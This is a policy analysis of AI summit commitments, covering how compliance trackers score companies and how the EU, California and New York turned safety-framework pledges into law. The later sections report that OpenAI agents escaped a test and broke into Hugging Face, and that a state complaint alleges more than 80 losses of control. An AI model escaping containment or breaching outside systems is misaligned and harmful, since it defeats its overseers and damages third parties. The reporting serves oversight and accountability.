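For the first pledge, it points to the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of six reports based on millions of anonymised conversations with its Claude models. The company also releases the underlying dataset so that outside economists can do their own analysis. The reports and dataset are the kind of evidence the pledge calls for, and they provide more than a few summary statistics would.

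The summit deserves little credit for this, though. Anthropic launched the index in February 2025, a year before New Delhi, and lists the same work under the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and a business pledge from Seoul. A company that already publishes such reports can meet the deadline by continuing to do so. The better test of the summit's influence will be whether companies that had published nothing similar, perhaps including the smaller Indian developers, begin to publish.

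Anthropic publishes multilingual benchmark results with its new models. It says that native speakers increasingly write the prompts and judge the answers in its tests, which avoids the problems with literal translation that the safety institutes found in their joint exercise. Around the time of the summit, it also announced evaluations with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, according to The Asia Group. That work is more closely connected to New Delhi than the index is, although Anthropic was opening its first Indian office at the time and had commercial reasons to improve its models' performance in Indian languages.

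### Does Pax Silica count as a result of the summit?

On 20 February, during the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for critical minerals, semiconductors and AI infrastructure. The group, which already included Japan, South Korea, Israel and the UK, aims to reduce its members' dependence on China. Vaishnaw signed for India alongside Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the US State Department.

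Kulkarni treats this as one of the summit's big announcements, whereas Nolan describes it as happening "on the sidelines". Whether it counts as an achievement of the summit depends on whether India would have joined anyway.

Kulkarni's view has some merit. The summit brought senior American officials to New Delhi, and a fixed date with the world's press present can speed up a negotiation that might otherwise drag on. The Asia Group reports that the United States chose the summit to unveil several other programmes, so it evidently thought the occasion useful.

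The case against crediting the summit with the signing is stronger. Pax Silica existed before the summit and had its own members and purpose. The declaration doesn't mention it and could hardly have done so, since China endorsed the declaration and Pax Silica members want to rely less on Chinese supply chains. India and the United States also had their own reasons to sign. Nolan sees the deal as a sign of warmer relations after a dispute over India's purchases of Russian oil. The two governments could have signed at an ordinary bilateral meeting a few weeks earlier or later.

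The summit therefore probably influenced when and where India joined Pax Silica, and perhaps how quickly, but it is hard to argue that the summit caused India to join. Pax Silica is best described as a deal signed during the summit. The company pledges are much easier to attribute to the summit, because the Indian government announced them as one of its outcomes and the companies' deadline is the next summit.

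India and the United States also agreed to an addendum in which they promised regulation that puts growth ahead of restriction. If every text signed that week counts as a result of the summit, this promise does too, along with a guidance note on how to govern AI. The addendum states the policy of two governments, and the other countries in New Delhi had no say in it.

The investment totals, which ranged from over $200 billion to over $250 billion, are also smaller under the same test. The Asia Group notes that Microsoft's $50 billion for the Global South was an existing commitment and that Google "reiterated" its plan for a $15 billion AI hub. Vaishnaw expected the $200 billion within two years, but Reliance's $110 billion is spread over seven years and Adani's $100 billion extends to 2035.

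### Groundwork, or thin texts?

Kulkarni acknowledges that none of the working-group documents is binding but calls them "necessary precursors to binding agreements". The argument is that governments need shared terms and habits of cooperation before they will accept obligations. This argument has some support. Casovan, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found more interest in global cooperation and shared tools than expected, and compared the mood to that at Bletchley Park. Nolan reports that Stuart Russell hoped the company pledges would start a process leading to binding international agreements on safety.

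"Necessary" is too strong, since governments negotiated the Vilnius Convention, a binding treaty, outside the summits. A hope about later agreements is also hard to test until someone proposes one. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House told TIME that full consensus on governing AI was "a far cry from reality", given how hard countries and companies are competing. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) looked to the UN's Global Dialogue to settle whether the New Delhi principles would become enforceable standards. The dialogue has since opened, but it is a forum for discussion, and governments would still have to decide separately to create enforceable standards.

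Research ICT Africa takes the opposite view, calling the governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin". It points out that Seoul had its network of institutes and Paris its sustainability coalition, while no new coalition of middle powers formed at New Delhi. This is true of governments, but fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the summit, according to The Asia Group.

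Other critics object to what the texts leave out. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that child safety, national security and loss of control were discussed urgently in the corridors but "didn't make it to the official outcome". *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that Amnesty International called the summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections". Amnesty is judging the summit by a standard that India never tried to meet. Brakel's criticism is harder to dismiss, although India published a working paper on child safety outside the declaration.

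The two views are easiest to compare with events by looking at the platforms. Most of the documents are online. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, a page from the government's AI programme, offers 12 of the summit's texts, including the declaration and the company pledges. The Impact Commons has a working website with real entries, though in April 2026 Mittal and Singh were still asking for an institution and a budget to support it. The science network, the inclusion alliance and the Trusted AI Commons have founding texts, but Kulkarni and Research ICT Africa describe the purposes of these bodies without mentioning a budget, staff or meeting schedule.

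On this evidence, "thin" is the fairer description of most of the documents so far. The Impact Commons is the main exception, because a court or health ministry can use it now without waiting for another agreement. If African courts adopt Adalat AI after their pilots, and if they found it through the Commons rather than through the company that sells it, that will be a modest example of the cooperation India had in mind.

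## How commitments outside the declaration are evaluated

The summits have no official body that checks whether governments and companies keep the promises in their secondary texts. Researchers, campaign groups and the companies themselves check instead, and their methods can give very different results for the same conduct. Depending on the method, the share of companies that kept the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework ranges from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent.

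### From a text to a score

An evaluator has to find the texts, extract the commitments, establish who has to act and by when, choose the evidence and give a score. The last step is attribution, which means showing that an action would not have happened without the summit.

The texts of these commitments can be hard to track because hosts spread them over several websites and sometimes change them. The British government's list of Seoul signatories, for example, grew from 16 companies to 20, so an evaluator should keep dated copies. Some hosts also announce more than a text contains, as Britain did with model testing. The evaluator then has to say whether the verdict applies to the announcement or the text.

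The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) has the most detailed rules for extracting commitments. It is a University of Toronto guide for researchers who assess the G7, G20 and BRICS summits. A sentence counts as a commitment only if the members agreed to it together and in public, and if it is precise enough to measure, politically binding, about the future, and addressed to the members themselves.

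Whether a sentence is politically binding usually depends on its verb. "Pledge", "will" and "intend to" make it binding, "support" and "promote" sometimes do, and "welcome" and "note" do not. By this standard, taking note of the New Delhi charter is not a commitment, but the Seoul ministers' "plan to collaborate" on risk thresholds probably is, because "plan to" means much the same as "intend to".

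The Toronto researchers also count each distinct action in a sentence as a separate commitment. This is sensible, because a government may do one and neglect another, but a sentence listing five easy actions can then count five times in an average.

Some commitments specify who has to act and by when. In the Seoul pledges, each named company promised a framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which set a deadline of 10 February 2025. The Paris statement on observatories for AI and work has neither a named party nor a date, so an evaluator who supplied them would be judging a promise that nobody made.

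The evidence needed to evaluate a commitment depends on what the commitment says. If a company committed to publishing a framework, the published document is enough to show that it did. To find out whether the company follows the framework, an evaluator would need test results, records of internal decisions and probably interviews with staff. Most evaluators rely on published documents because those are the evidence they can get.

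### The G7 scale

The G7 Research Group, a network of academics, professionals and student volunteers based in Toronto, has scored governments' promises every year since 1996. It gives each member one of three scores for each commitment:

- **+1** for full or nearly full compliance
- **0** for partial compliance or work in progress
- **−1** for failure, or for acting against the commitment

The group then averages the scores. To turn an average into a percentage, it adds 1, divides by 2 and multiplies by 100, so −1 becomes 0 per cent, 0 becomes 50 per cent and +1 becomes 100 per cent.

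At their 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, the G7 leaders promised to work to ensure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave France a compliance score of 0 and the other seven members, including the EU, +1. The average is +0.88, which converts to 94 per cent.

Members did slightly less well on two AI commitments from the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. One was to keep investing in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI, and the other was to use AI to make energy systems and supply chains more secure. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives each an average score of +0.75, or 88 per cent, compared with 80 per cent across all 20 commitments assessed.

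The group's other figures cover more than AI. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, Kirton (2026) puts average compliance with six AI, quantum and digital commitments from Kananaskis at 91 per cent, but only two of the six are specifically about AI. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* dates the G7's first AI commitments to 2018. It gives a long-run compliance average of 74 per cent for the 22 commitments on these technologies that the group has assessed, slightly below the G7's 78 per cent for all subjects. Britain has the highest score, at 90 per cent, and Italy the lowest, at 51 per cent.

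None of these scores covers a text from an AI summit, but the method would be easy to apply to one. Toronto researchers have already used it for a Caribbean summit on non-communicable diseases. On this scale, most of the 28 parties to the Seoul ministerial statement would get −1 for follow-through on their plan to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit. Britain might get 0, since its institute at least held a conference on companies' frameworks.

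A high G7 score can be misleading, partly because the group assesses only a few commitments from each summit, including 20 of 469 from Apulia and 20 of 148 from Kananaskis. The selectors try to represent the whole summit, but the manual also lets them consider whether reliable information is available and whether members can comply within a year. Vague or slow-to-fulfill commitments are therefore more likely to be left out.

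Some promises are also very easy to keep. A government that promises to "sustain" its investment in AI programmes complies if it doesn't cut them. The Toronto manual corrects for this by halving the scores of commitments that require members to do no more than before. At the interim stage of the Kananaskis assessment, the correction lowered the overall result from 75 to 61 per cent.

Most of the supposed paradox in the corrected figures comes from the correction itself. The manual calls it a paradox that members scored 78 per cent on ambitious commitments and only 35 per cent on unambitious ones. The 35 per cent is the score after halving, so the original must have been about 70 per cent.

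The date of an assessment can matter as much as the scoring formula. At the interim stage in December 2024, the United States scored 95 per cent on the Apulia commitments. By May 2025, four months after Donald Trump returned to office, its score had fallen to 75 per cent.

### One tracker, four results

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker when the companies' deadline expired. It graded each of the 16 original signatories. Anthropic's B− was the highest grade, and six companies got an F. The group found that ten companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It also thought every company's risk thresholds were vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

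ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the tracker's results in more detail, with six companies fully compliant, four partly compliant and six falling short. The result depends on what is counted. For example, six companies complied if only full compliance counts, and ten did if partial compliance counts too. Counting published frameworks gives another result.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
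|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance only | 6 ÷ 16 | 37.5% | How many companies did everything they promised? |
| Half credit for partial compliance | (6 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 16 | 50% | How far had the companies got, on average? |
| G7 scale | (6 × 1 + 4 × 0 + 6 × −1) ÷ 16 | 0 | Did full successes outnumber failures? |
| Published frameworks, all signatories | 12 ÷ 20 | 60% | How many companies have published a framework at all? |

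The second and third results are equivalent. An average of 0 on the G7 scale converts to 50 per cent because partial compliance gets half the credit of full compliance. A reader who saw only the 0 could easily think the companies had done nothing.

The 60 per cent figure differs from the others in three ways. It comes from METR's list at the end of 2025, ten months after the tracker appeared. It includes the four companies that joined late, and it counts a thin framework the same as a thorough one. Of the original 16 signatories, ten (62.5 per cent) had published a framework.

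That ten is the sum of the tracker's six full and four partial cases, so the partial cases are probably companies that published something the Midas Project found inadequate. If so, the figures of 37.5 and 62.5 per cent differ because the two sides disagree about the quality of four documents, and they would agree on which companies published nothing.

For most purposes, the count of ten out of 16 is the best place to start because it needs the least judgement. The tracker's stricter figure is useful as a second step. It depends on one small campaign group's reading of the commitments' eight paragraphs, but those paragraphs do require more than a document with the right title. The letter grades are harder to use to measure compliance because they also reflect the quality of a framework, so a company could publish on time, include everything it had promised and still get a B−.

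All four calculations weight every company equally. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all published frameworks, while Inflection AI and Samsung have not, so the percentages understate the share of frontier development covered by a framework. The calculations also don't measure whether any company has followed its framework.

### Grading conduct from public documents

Two larger studies tried to assess what companies do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied eight voluntary commitments, similar to those made in Seoul, that the Biden administration obtained from 15 companies in 2023. The commitments cover subjects such as testing models, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Apple joined in 2024.

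The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. They then searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for an indicator if the documents showed that it had done what the text required, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed the cases where their scores differed.

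The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple was last with 13. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because both had signed agreements with the American AI safety institute. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

The rubric makes the judgements easy to check, because the team published a source and a reason for each score. This openness also reveals how fragile some of the results are:

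- The two scorers agreed on 75.6 per cent of the scores. Since companies earned about half of the available points, two people scoring at random at that rate would also have agreed about half the time. Much of the White House text is evidently too vague for two careful readers to interpret in the same way.
- The average is 53 per cent if every indicator counts equally, but 49 per cent if every commitment does, because some commitments have seven indicators and others only two.
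- Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated images and audio, mainly because those that make no such models got full credit automatically. Among the eight that do make them, the average was 84 per cent.
- The study gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17 per cent in the abstract and 23 per cent in the results. The difference comes from a single company, Palantir, which scores zero in the text and 100 per cent in the table.

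The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on expert judgement. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, partly through a survey, and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. Seven outside reviewers then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

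The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Two Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which signed at Seoul as Zhipu AI, got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

An expert panel can notice things that a yes-or-no indicator misses. The reviewers criticised xAI, for example, because it had no procedure connecting its risk thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. In a rubric, xAI would get the point for having thresholds. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that seven experts agreed or that some gave an A and others an F. Readers also can't see the weights, so it is hard to say what a company would have to change to get a higher grade.

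The index is also a poor measure of compliance with any particular promise. On safety frameworks, Alibaba got a D− although it has no published framework and never signed the Seoul commitments, while Mistral, which promised to publish one, got an F. The institute explains that Alibaba's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation. Regulation may be a fair basis for judging how safely a company operates, but it isn't evidence that the company kept a promise.

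### Companies' reports on themselves

A third approach is to ask the companies, which know more about their own conduct than any outsider does. In February 2025 the OECD launched the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary scheme through which the companies that made the New Delhi pledges are expected to describe their progress. Its questions follow the G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD publishes the answers without scoring them.

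The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD analysed 20 of them in *How are AI developers managing risks?* and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. Its press release, reposted in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, made the stronger claim that leading developers were "taking significant steps". The evidence was the developers' own answers, so it is safer to conclude that they reported taking such steps.

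The OECD says that listing an organisation on its website is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The organisations' reports are hard to compare because many of the questions are open-ended. A summary by the Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, lists recommendations for later rounds, including more structured guidance and clearer information on auditing, so that readers can tell what an organisation has done from what it intends to do.

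A second version followed in May 2026, with a simpler form and separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or only use AI (OECD, 2026). More than 50 organisations have promised to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Wider participation will show how ordinary organisations handle AI, but it will be less useful for checking whether the few companies with the most dangerous models are keeping their promises.

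Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page is a more useful self-report because it links the company's actions to particular pledges. Wang and colleagues recommend the format to other companies but caution that such a page doesn't prove the company has met any outside standard.

A week after the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, promised in *Building Momentum* to track commitments from all the AI summits. In July, it announced that it would do this through a "Global AI Progress Hub", where organisations will document their actions and results, and an annual report with an independent assessment of the evidence (Partnership on AI, 2026). The hub is to open to the public in spring 2027, shortly before the Geneva summit.

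Nobody keeps a single record of what participants promised at each summit and what followed. This is the biggest gap in the present arrangements, and the hub could fill it. Its success will depend on whether the annual report lists organisations that did nothing. Because contributions are voluntary, the archive will fill up with successes, and the companies that missed the Seoul deadline have little reason to submit an entry saying so. Some of Partnership on AI's partners also fund the project, so the organisation should publish its methods before any verdicts.

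### What public evidence misses

Some commitments leave few public traces even when a company keeps them. A developer that explained exactly how it protects its model weights would help thieves steal them. Governments planned at Bletchley Park to share test results with each other, and they may have good reasons to do so privately. An evaluator who finds no public evidence therefore can't tell whether a commitment like these was kept.

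Evaluators differ in how they score governments and companies that publish no evidence of keeping a promise. If an exhaustive search finds no evidence, the Toronto researchers give a government −1, the same score as for deliberately breaking a promise. Wang and colleagues give no point. Both rules put pressure on governments and companies to publish more, which is reasonable when the promise was public, but the scores then measure both conduct and openness. For example, under Wang and colleagues' rule, a company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed.

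The Future of Life Institute's survey was meant to reduce this problem, but only five of the nine companies completed it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and they took the last four places in the index. Not answering may have lowered their grades, or companies with little to report may have been less willing to answer, and readers can't tell which from the published grades.

An evaluator's interests matter too. The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute campaign for stricter safety measures, and a harsh grade supports their case. Companies that report on themselves, and hosts that want their summit to look successful, have an incentive to be lenient. These incentives are a reason to look at the criteria before the grade, though they don't make any particular score wrong.

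Evaluators using different methods ranked the leading companies in a similar order, so the order seems fairly reliable. Anthropic came first with both campaign groups and second in the White House study, and OpenAI and Google also did well in that study and in the institute's index. The scores themselves do not seem as dependable, because they vary with the standard used. Anthropic got 80 per cent when judged on whether it did what a loosely worded pledge required, but a C+ when judged on whether its precautions were adequate to the danger. All three evaluators worked mainly from public documents, so they may have ranked companies higher for publishing more.

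Companies dispute some of the verdicts. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, because a developer that hands over its weights can't control how customers use the model. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework, since Meta has also released open-weight models and has published one.

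Two disputes in the White House study were about what a promise meant, and clearer wording in 2023 would have prevented them. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers gave it credit for public reporting, but held that information sharing had to go beyond what was already public. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for people who report security flaws, without saying whether they covered its AI systems. The researchers' reading is more convincing in both cases. Under Meta's reading, a single action would satisfy two separate promises, and under Salesforce's, a general security programme would count as one specific to AI.

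### Testing whether the summit made the difference

A high compliance score doesn't show that a summit achieved anything. The Toronto manual explicitly allows a government to get +1 for doing by chance what it had promised, and if the government had already done everything required before the summit, it usually gets +1 for not reversing it. These rules are sensible for measuring compliance, but neither case would count as evidence that the summit influenced what the government did.

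Four checks can help to establish attribution:

1. What had each party already done before the summit?
2. Did the action come close to the deadline?
3. Did similar parties that made no promise do the same?
4. What do the people who took the decision say, and do dated drafts or budgets support them?

The Seoul frameworks are a good test case. Ten of the original 16 signatories have published one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had done so before the companies announced their commitments, so the summit can't have caused their first frameworks, although it may have influenced later versions. Anthropic's page links its framework to the Seoul commitments, but the framework is eight months older than the summit. Seoul could therefore have caused at most seven of the ten companies to publish a framework, or 44 per cent of the 16 original signatories.

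Of those seven companies, Naver published in the summer of 2024. The other six on METR's list (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) published in the first ten days of February 2025, though xAI's document was only a draft. Those six dates fall in the last two weeks of the 265 days between the openings of the Seoul and Paris summits. If the seven companies had chosen their dates at random from that period, on average fewer than one would have published in those two weeks.

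Six companies in three countries published their frameworks in the same ten days, which is strong evidence that the deadline determined when they published. The EU was drafting rules for the same kind of model, and some rivals already had frameworks, but neither pressure explains why they all chose those dates. The timing is weaker evidence that the companies would not have published without the deadline. A company that had planned a framework for later in 2025 might have brought it forward to avoid embarrassment in Paris.

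Comparison with companies that never signed should help here, and the July 2026 index covers two of them.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Full framework published | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | B− |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | C |
| Meta | yes | yes | C− |
| xAI | yes | yes | D |
| Z.ai | yes | no | D− |
| Mistral | yes | no | F |
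| Alibaba Cloud | no | no | D− |
| DeepSeek | no | no | F |

The index offers little evidence that signing the summit commitments led companies to adopt frameworks. Five of the seven signatories have a framework and neither of the two non-signatories does, but both non-signatories are Chinese. Z.ai, the only Chinese signatory, has no framework either, so signing made no visible difference within China. The index includes no non-signatories from outside China to compare with the other six signatories. The hosts persuaded nearly all the leading Western developers to join, which was good for the commitments but made their effect harder to measure.

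A larger comparison would face another problem, because companies choose whether to sign. The first seven companies to make the White House pledges scored 69 per cent on average, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledges better. Similarly, the companies most willing to sign at Seoul may also have been the most likely to write a framework without being asked.

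Interviews could settle some of this. An evaluator would ask each of the six companies when staff began drafting, who set the publication date and whether an earlier plan existed, and would request dated drafts. People who have since left a company may be franker than those who still work there. Every witness has some reason to give a biased answer. Company staff may prefer to describe safety as their own idea, and former summit officials may prefer to credit the summit, so a draft from April 2024 would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

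No one appears to have published interviews of this kind. On the public evidence, the summit very probably set the date for six frameworks, and some of them probably would not exist without it. The fixed date seems to have been more effective at getting companies to publish than the eight paragraphs were at determining what they wrote. The tracker found that four companies had only partly complied, and the Midas Project named Meta and xAI among those that had not met every requirement.

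Evaluators could do better with the New Delhi pledges because the deadline for publishing statistics on AI use is still six months away. They could record now which of the 13 companies already publish such statistics and in how much detail. Wang and colleagues also recommend that companies report six months after making a pledge and explain what they have changed because of it. The New Delhi companies could have published such reports in August 2026.

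## How summit commitments entered law

The Seoul pledges have no legal force, but developers of the most advanced AI now face similar requirements in the European Union and California, and will face them in New York from 1 January 2027. Most of the pledges' main elements have a counterpart in at least one of the three, but only the EU has a close counterpart to the promise to halt. Whether the summit caused any of this is less clear, because some companies had safety frameworks before Seoul and legislators had already begun work.

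### Three ways to give a framework legal force

The EU's AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act covers these duties in a few lines, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the writing of a code of practice that adds practical detail. The code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. Its safety and security chapter is the part that resembles the Seoul pledges, and the Commission says this chapter concerns only the few developers whose models pose systemic risk.

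Companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who led the drafting describe the chapter as specifying "a way of complying" with part of the Act, so a company that does not sign has to comply in some other way. Even for a company that signs, following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" (European Commission, 2025).

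California chose a more direct method. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Each developer decides most of what its framework contains, but the state can penalise it for not following that framework.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended version closely follows California's law.

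### What became a duty and what did not

| Element | Seoul pledges | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | yes, with exceptions for sensitive details | full text to the regulator, public summary only where needed | yes | yes |
| Thresholds | company sets its own | company sets its own, for four listed risks | company sets its own | company sets its own |
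| Assessing risk before release | yes | yes, with a report to the regulator | public summary on release | public report on release |
| Reporting incidents | not included | within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | within 72 hours |
| Outside evaluation | explain its role, "if at all" | required, with exceptions | explain its role | explain its role |
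| Promise to halt | yes, in extreme cases | yes, if the risk is unacceptable | no general duty | no general duty |

The duty to have a framework has survived best, although the EU weakened the commitment to public disclosure. Under the code, companies give their frameworks to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, but publish a summary only if this helps to assess or reduce the risks. This gives European officials more access than the Seoul pledges offered them, though it may leave the public with less information.

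None of the three instruments contains the shared thresholds that the Seoul ministers hoped for. The EU comes closest by listing four risks for which every signatory to the chapter must set measurable levels: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. The American laws define a "catastrophic risk" by its effects. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York's definition covers the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. This gives companies a common definition of catastrophe but doesn't specify how capable a model has to be before it becomes too dangerous.

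On outside evaluation, the code is much stronger than the pledges. A signatory must use qualified independent evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or it has looked for evaluators and found none. California only requires a company to explain how it uses outside evaluators. In September 2026 the state added two laws on auditors. One sets criteria for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register by 2029 and bars unregistered people from certain audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, but a software trade association opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

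The EU has a counterpart to the promise to halt. Companies that sign the chapter agree to keep developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. As at Seoul, the company makes that judgement first, but the Commission can demand its evidence and, under the AI Act, can ultimately order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Two American state legislatures passed similar provisions, but neither took effect. California's SB 1047, a broader 2024 bill, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without considering how risky its use was. New York's legislature passed a comparable ban in 2025, but amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated removed it.

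A company in California could still bind itself to a halt by writing it into the framework it publishes under SB 53, but it can also put that commitment in a separate, voluntary document. Anthropic separated the two kinds of document in December 2025, when it published a framework for complying with the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A developer may also change its legal framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, much as the Seoul text lets companies change their approaches if they explain why. The law makes breaking a promise riskier, which gives cautious legal departments some reason to promise less.

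### Which Seoul signatories have to comply

| Instrument | Developers covered | Maximum penalty | Enforcement begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | those whose models pose systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 for new models, August 2027 for older ones |
| SB 53 | framework duty: revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
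| RAISE Act | the same revenue and computing limits | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

By August 2025, nine of the 16 original Seoul signatories had signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it. Signing matters most for Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. If one of its models poses systemic risk, European law could require it to produce one.

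The American laws probably cover fewer of the Seoul companies. Neither law names specific companies, but their thresholds for revenue and computing power almost certainly cover Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All five had already published a framework. Smaller signatories such as Inflection AI and Magic are unlikely to reach the revenue threshold, so the laws will do little about the companies that ignored the Seoul deadline.

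The EU's penalties can be much larger than California's. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million per violation in California. Violations in California include failing to publish a framework or report an incident, according to the law firm Steptoe. A company could commit several at once, but ten would cost this developer at most $10 million, or 0.1% of its revenue.

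### The incident that California's law missed

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog behind the Seoul tracker, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. There is no public sign that California has fined OpenAI over this, but the same accusation against a Seoul signatory in 2024 would have threatened only its reputation.

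A much more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the attack even though it was not legally required to.

The legislature had narrowed the bill before passing it, which probably explains the gap. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed companies' assessments of models used only internally from the public reports, leaving confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*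 (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major developer to call for changes. The company wanted the new duty to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information. That definition is narrow, but it fits the Hugging Face attack well.

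New York may have the same gap. Bot Mutiny reports that loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident there if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack apparently caused neither. Even when the law applies, the public may learn little, because New York exempts incident reports from its public records law.

New York is building an organisation to enforce its rules. Its new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The office opened registration for large developers on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). The EU's AI Office already has staff, but it has had the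 power to enforce the rules on new models only since August, so there has been very little time for an investigation to end in a fine.

### Older laws can reach voluntary promises

California Attorney General Rob Bonta separately opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public", according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

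The case cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, then ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

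If a company tells customers that it follows a safety framework and a court finds that it didn't, the false statement may be unlawful even though the promise was voluntary. A prosecutor could in principle use a Seoul pledge this way, although the company might reply that phrases such as "as appropriate" left it free to act as it did.

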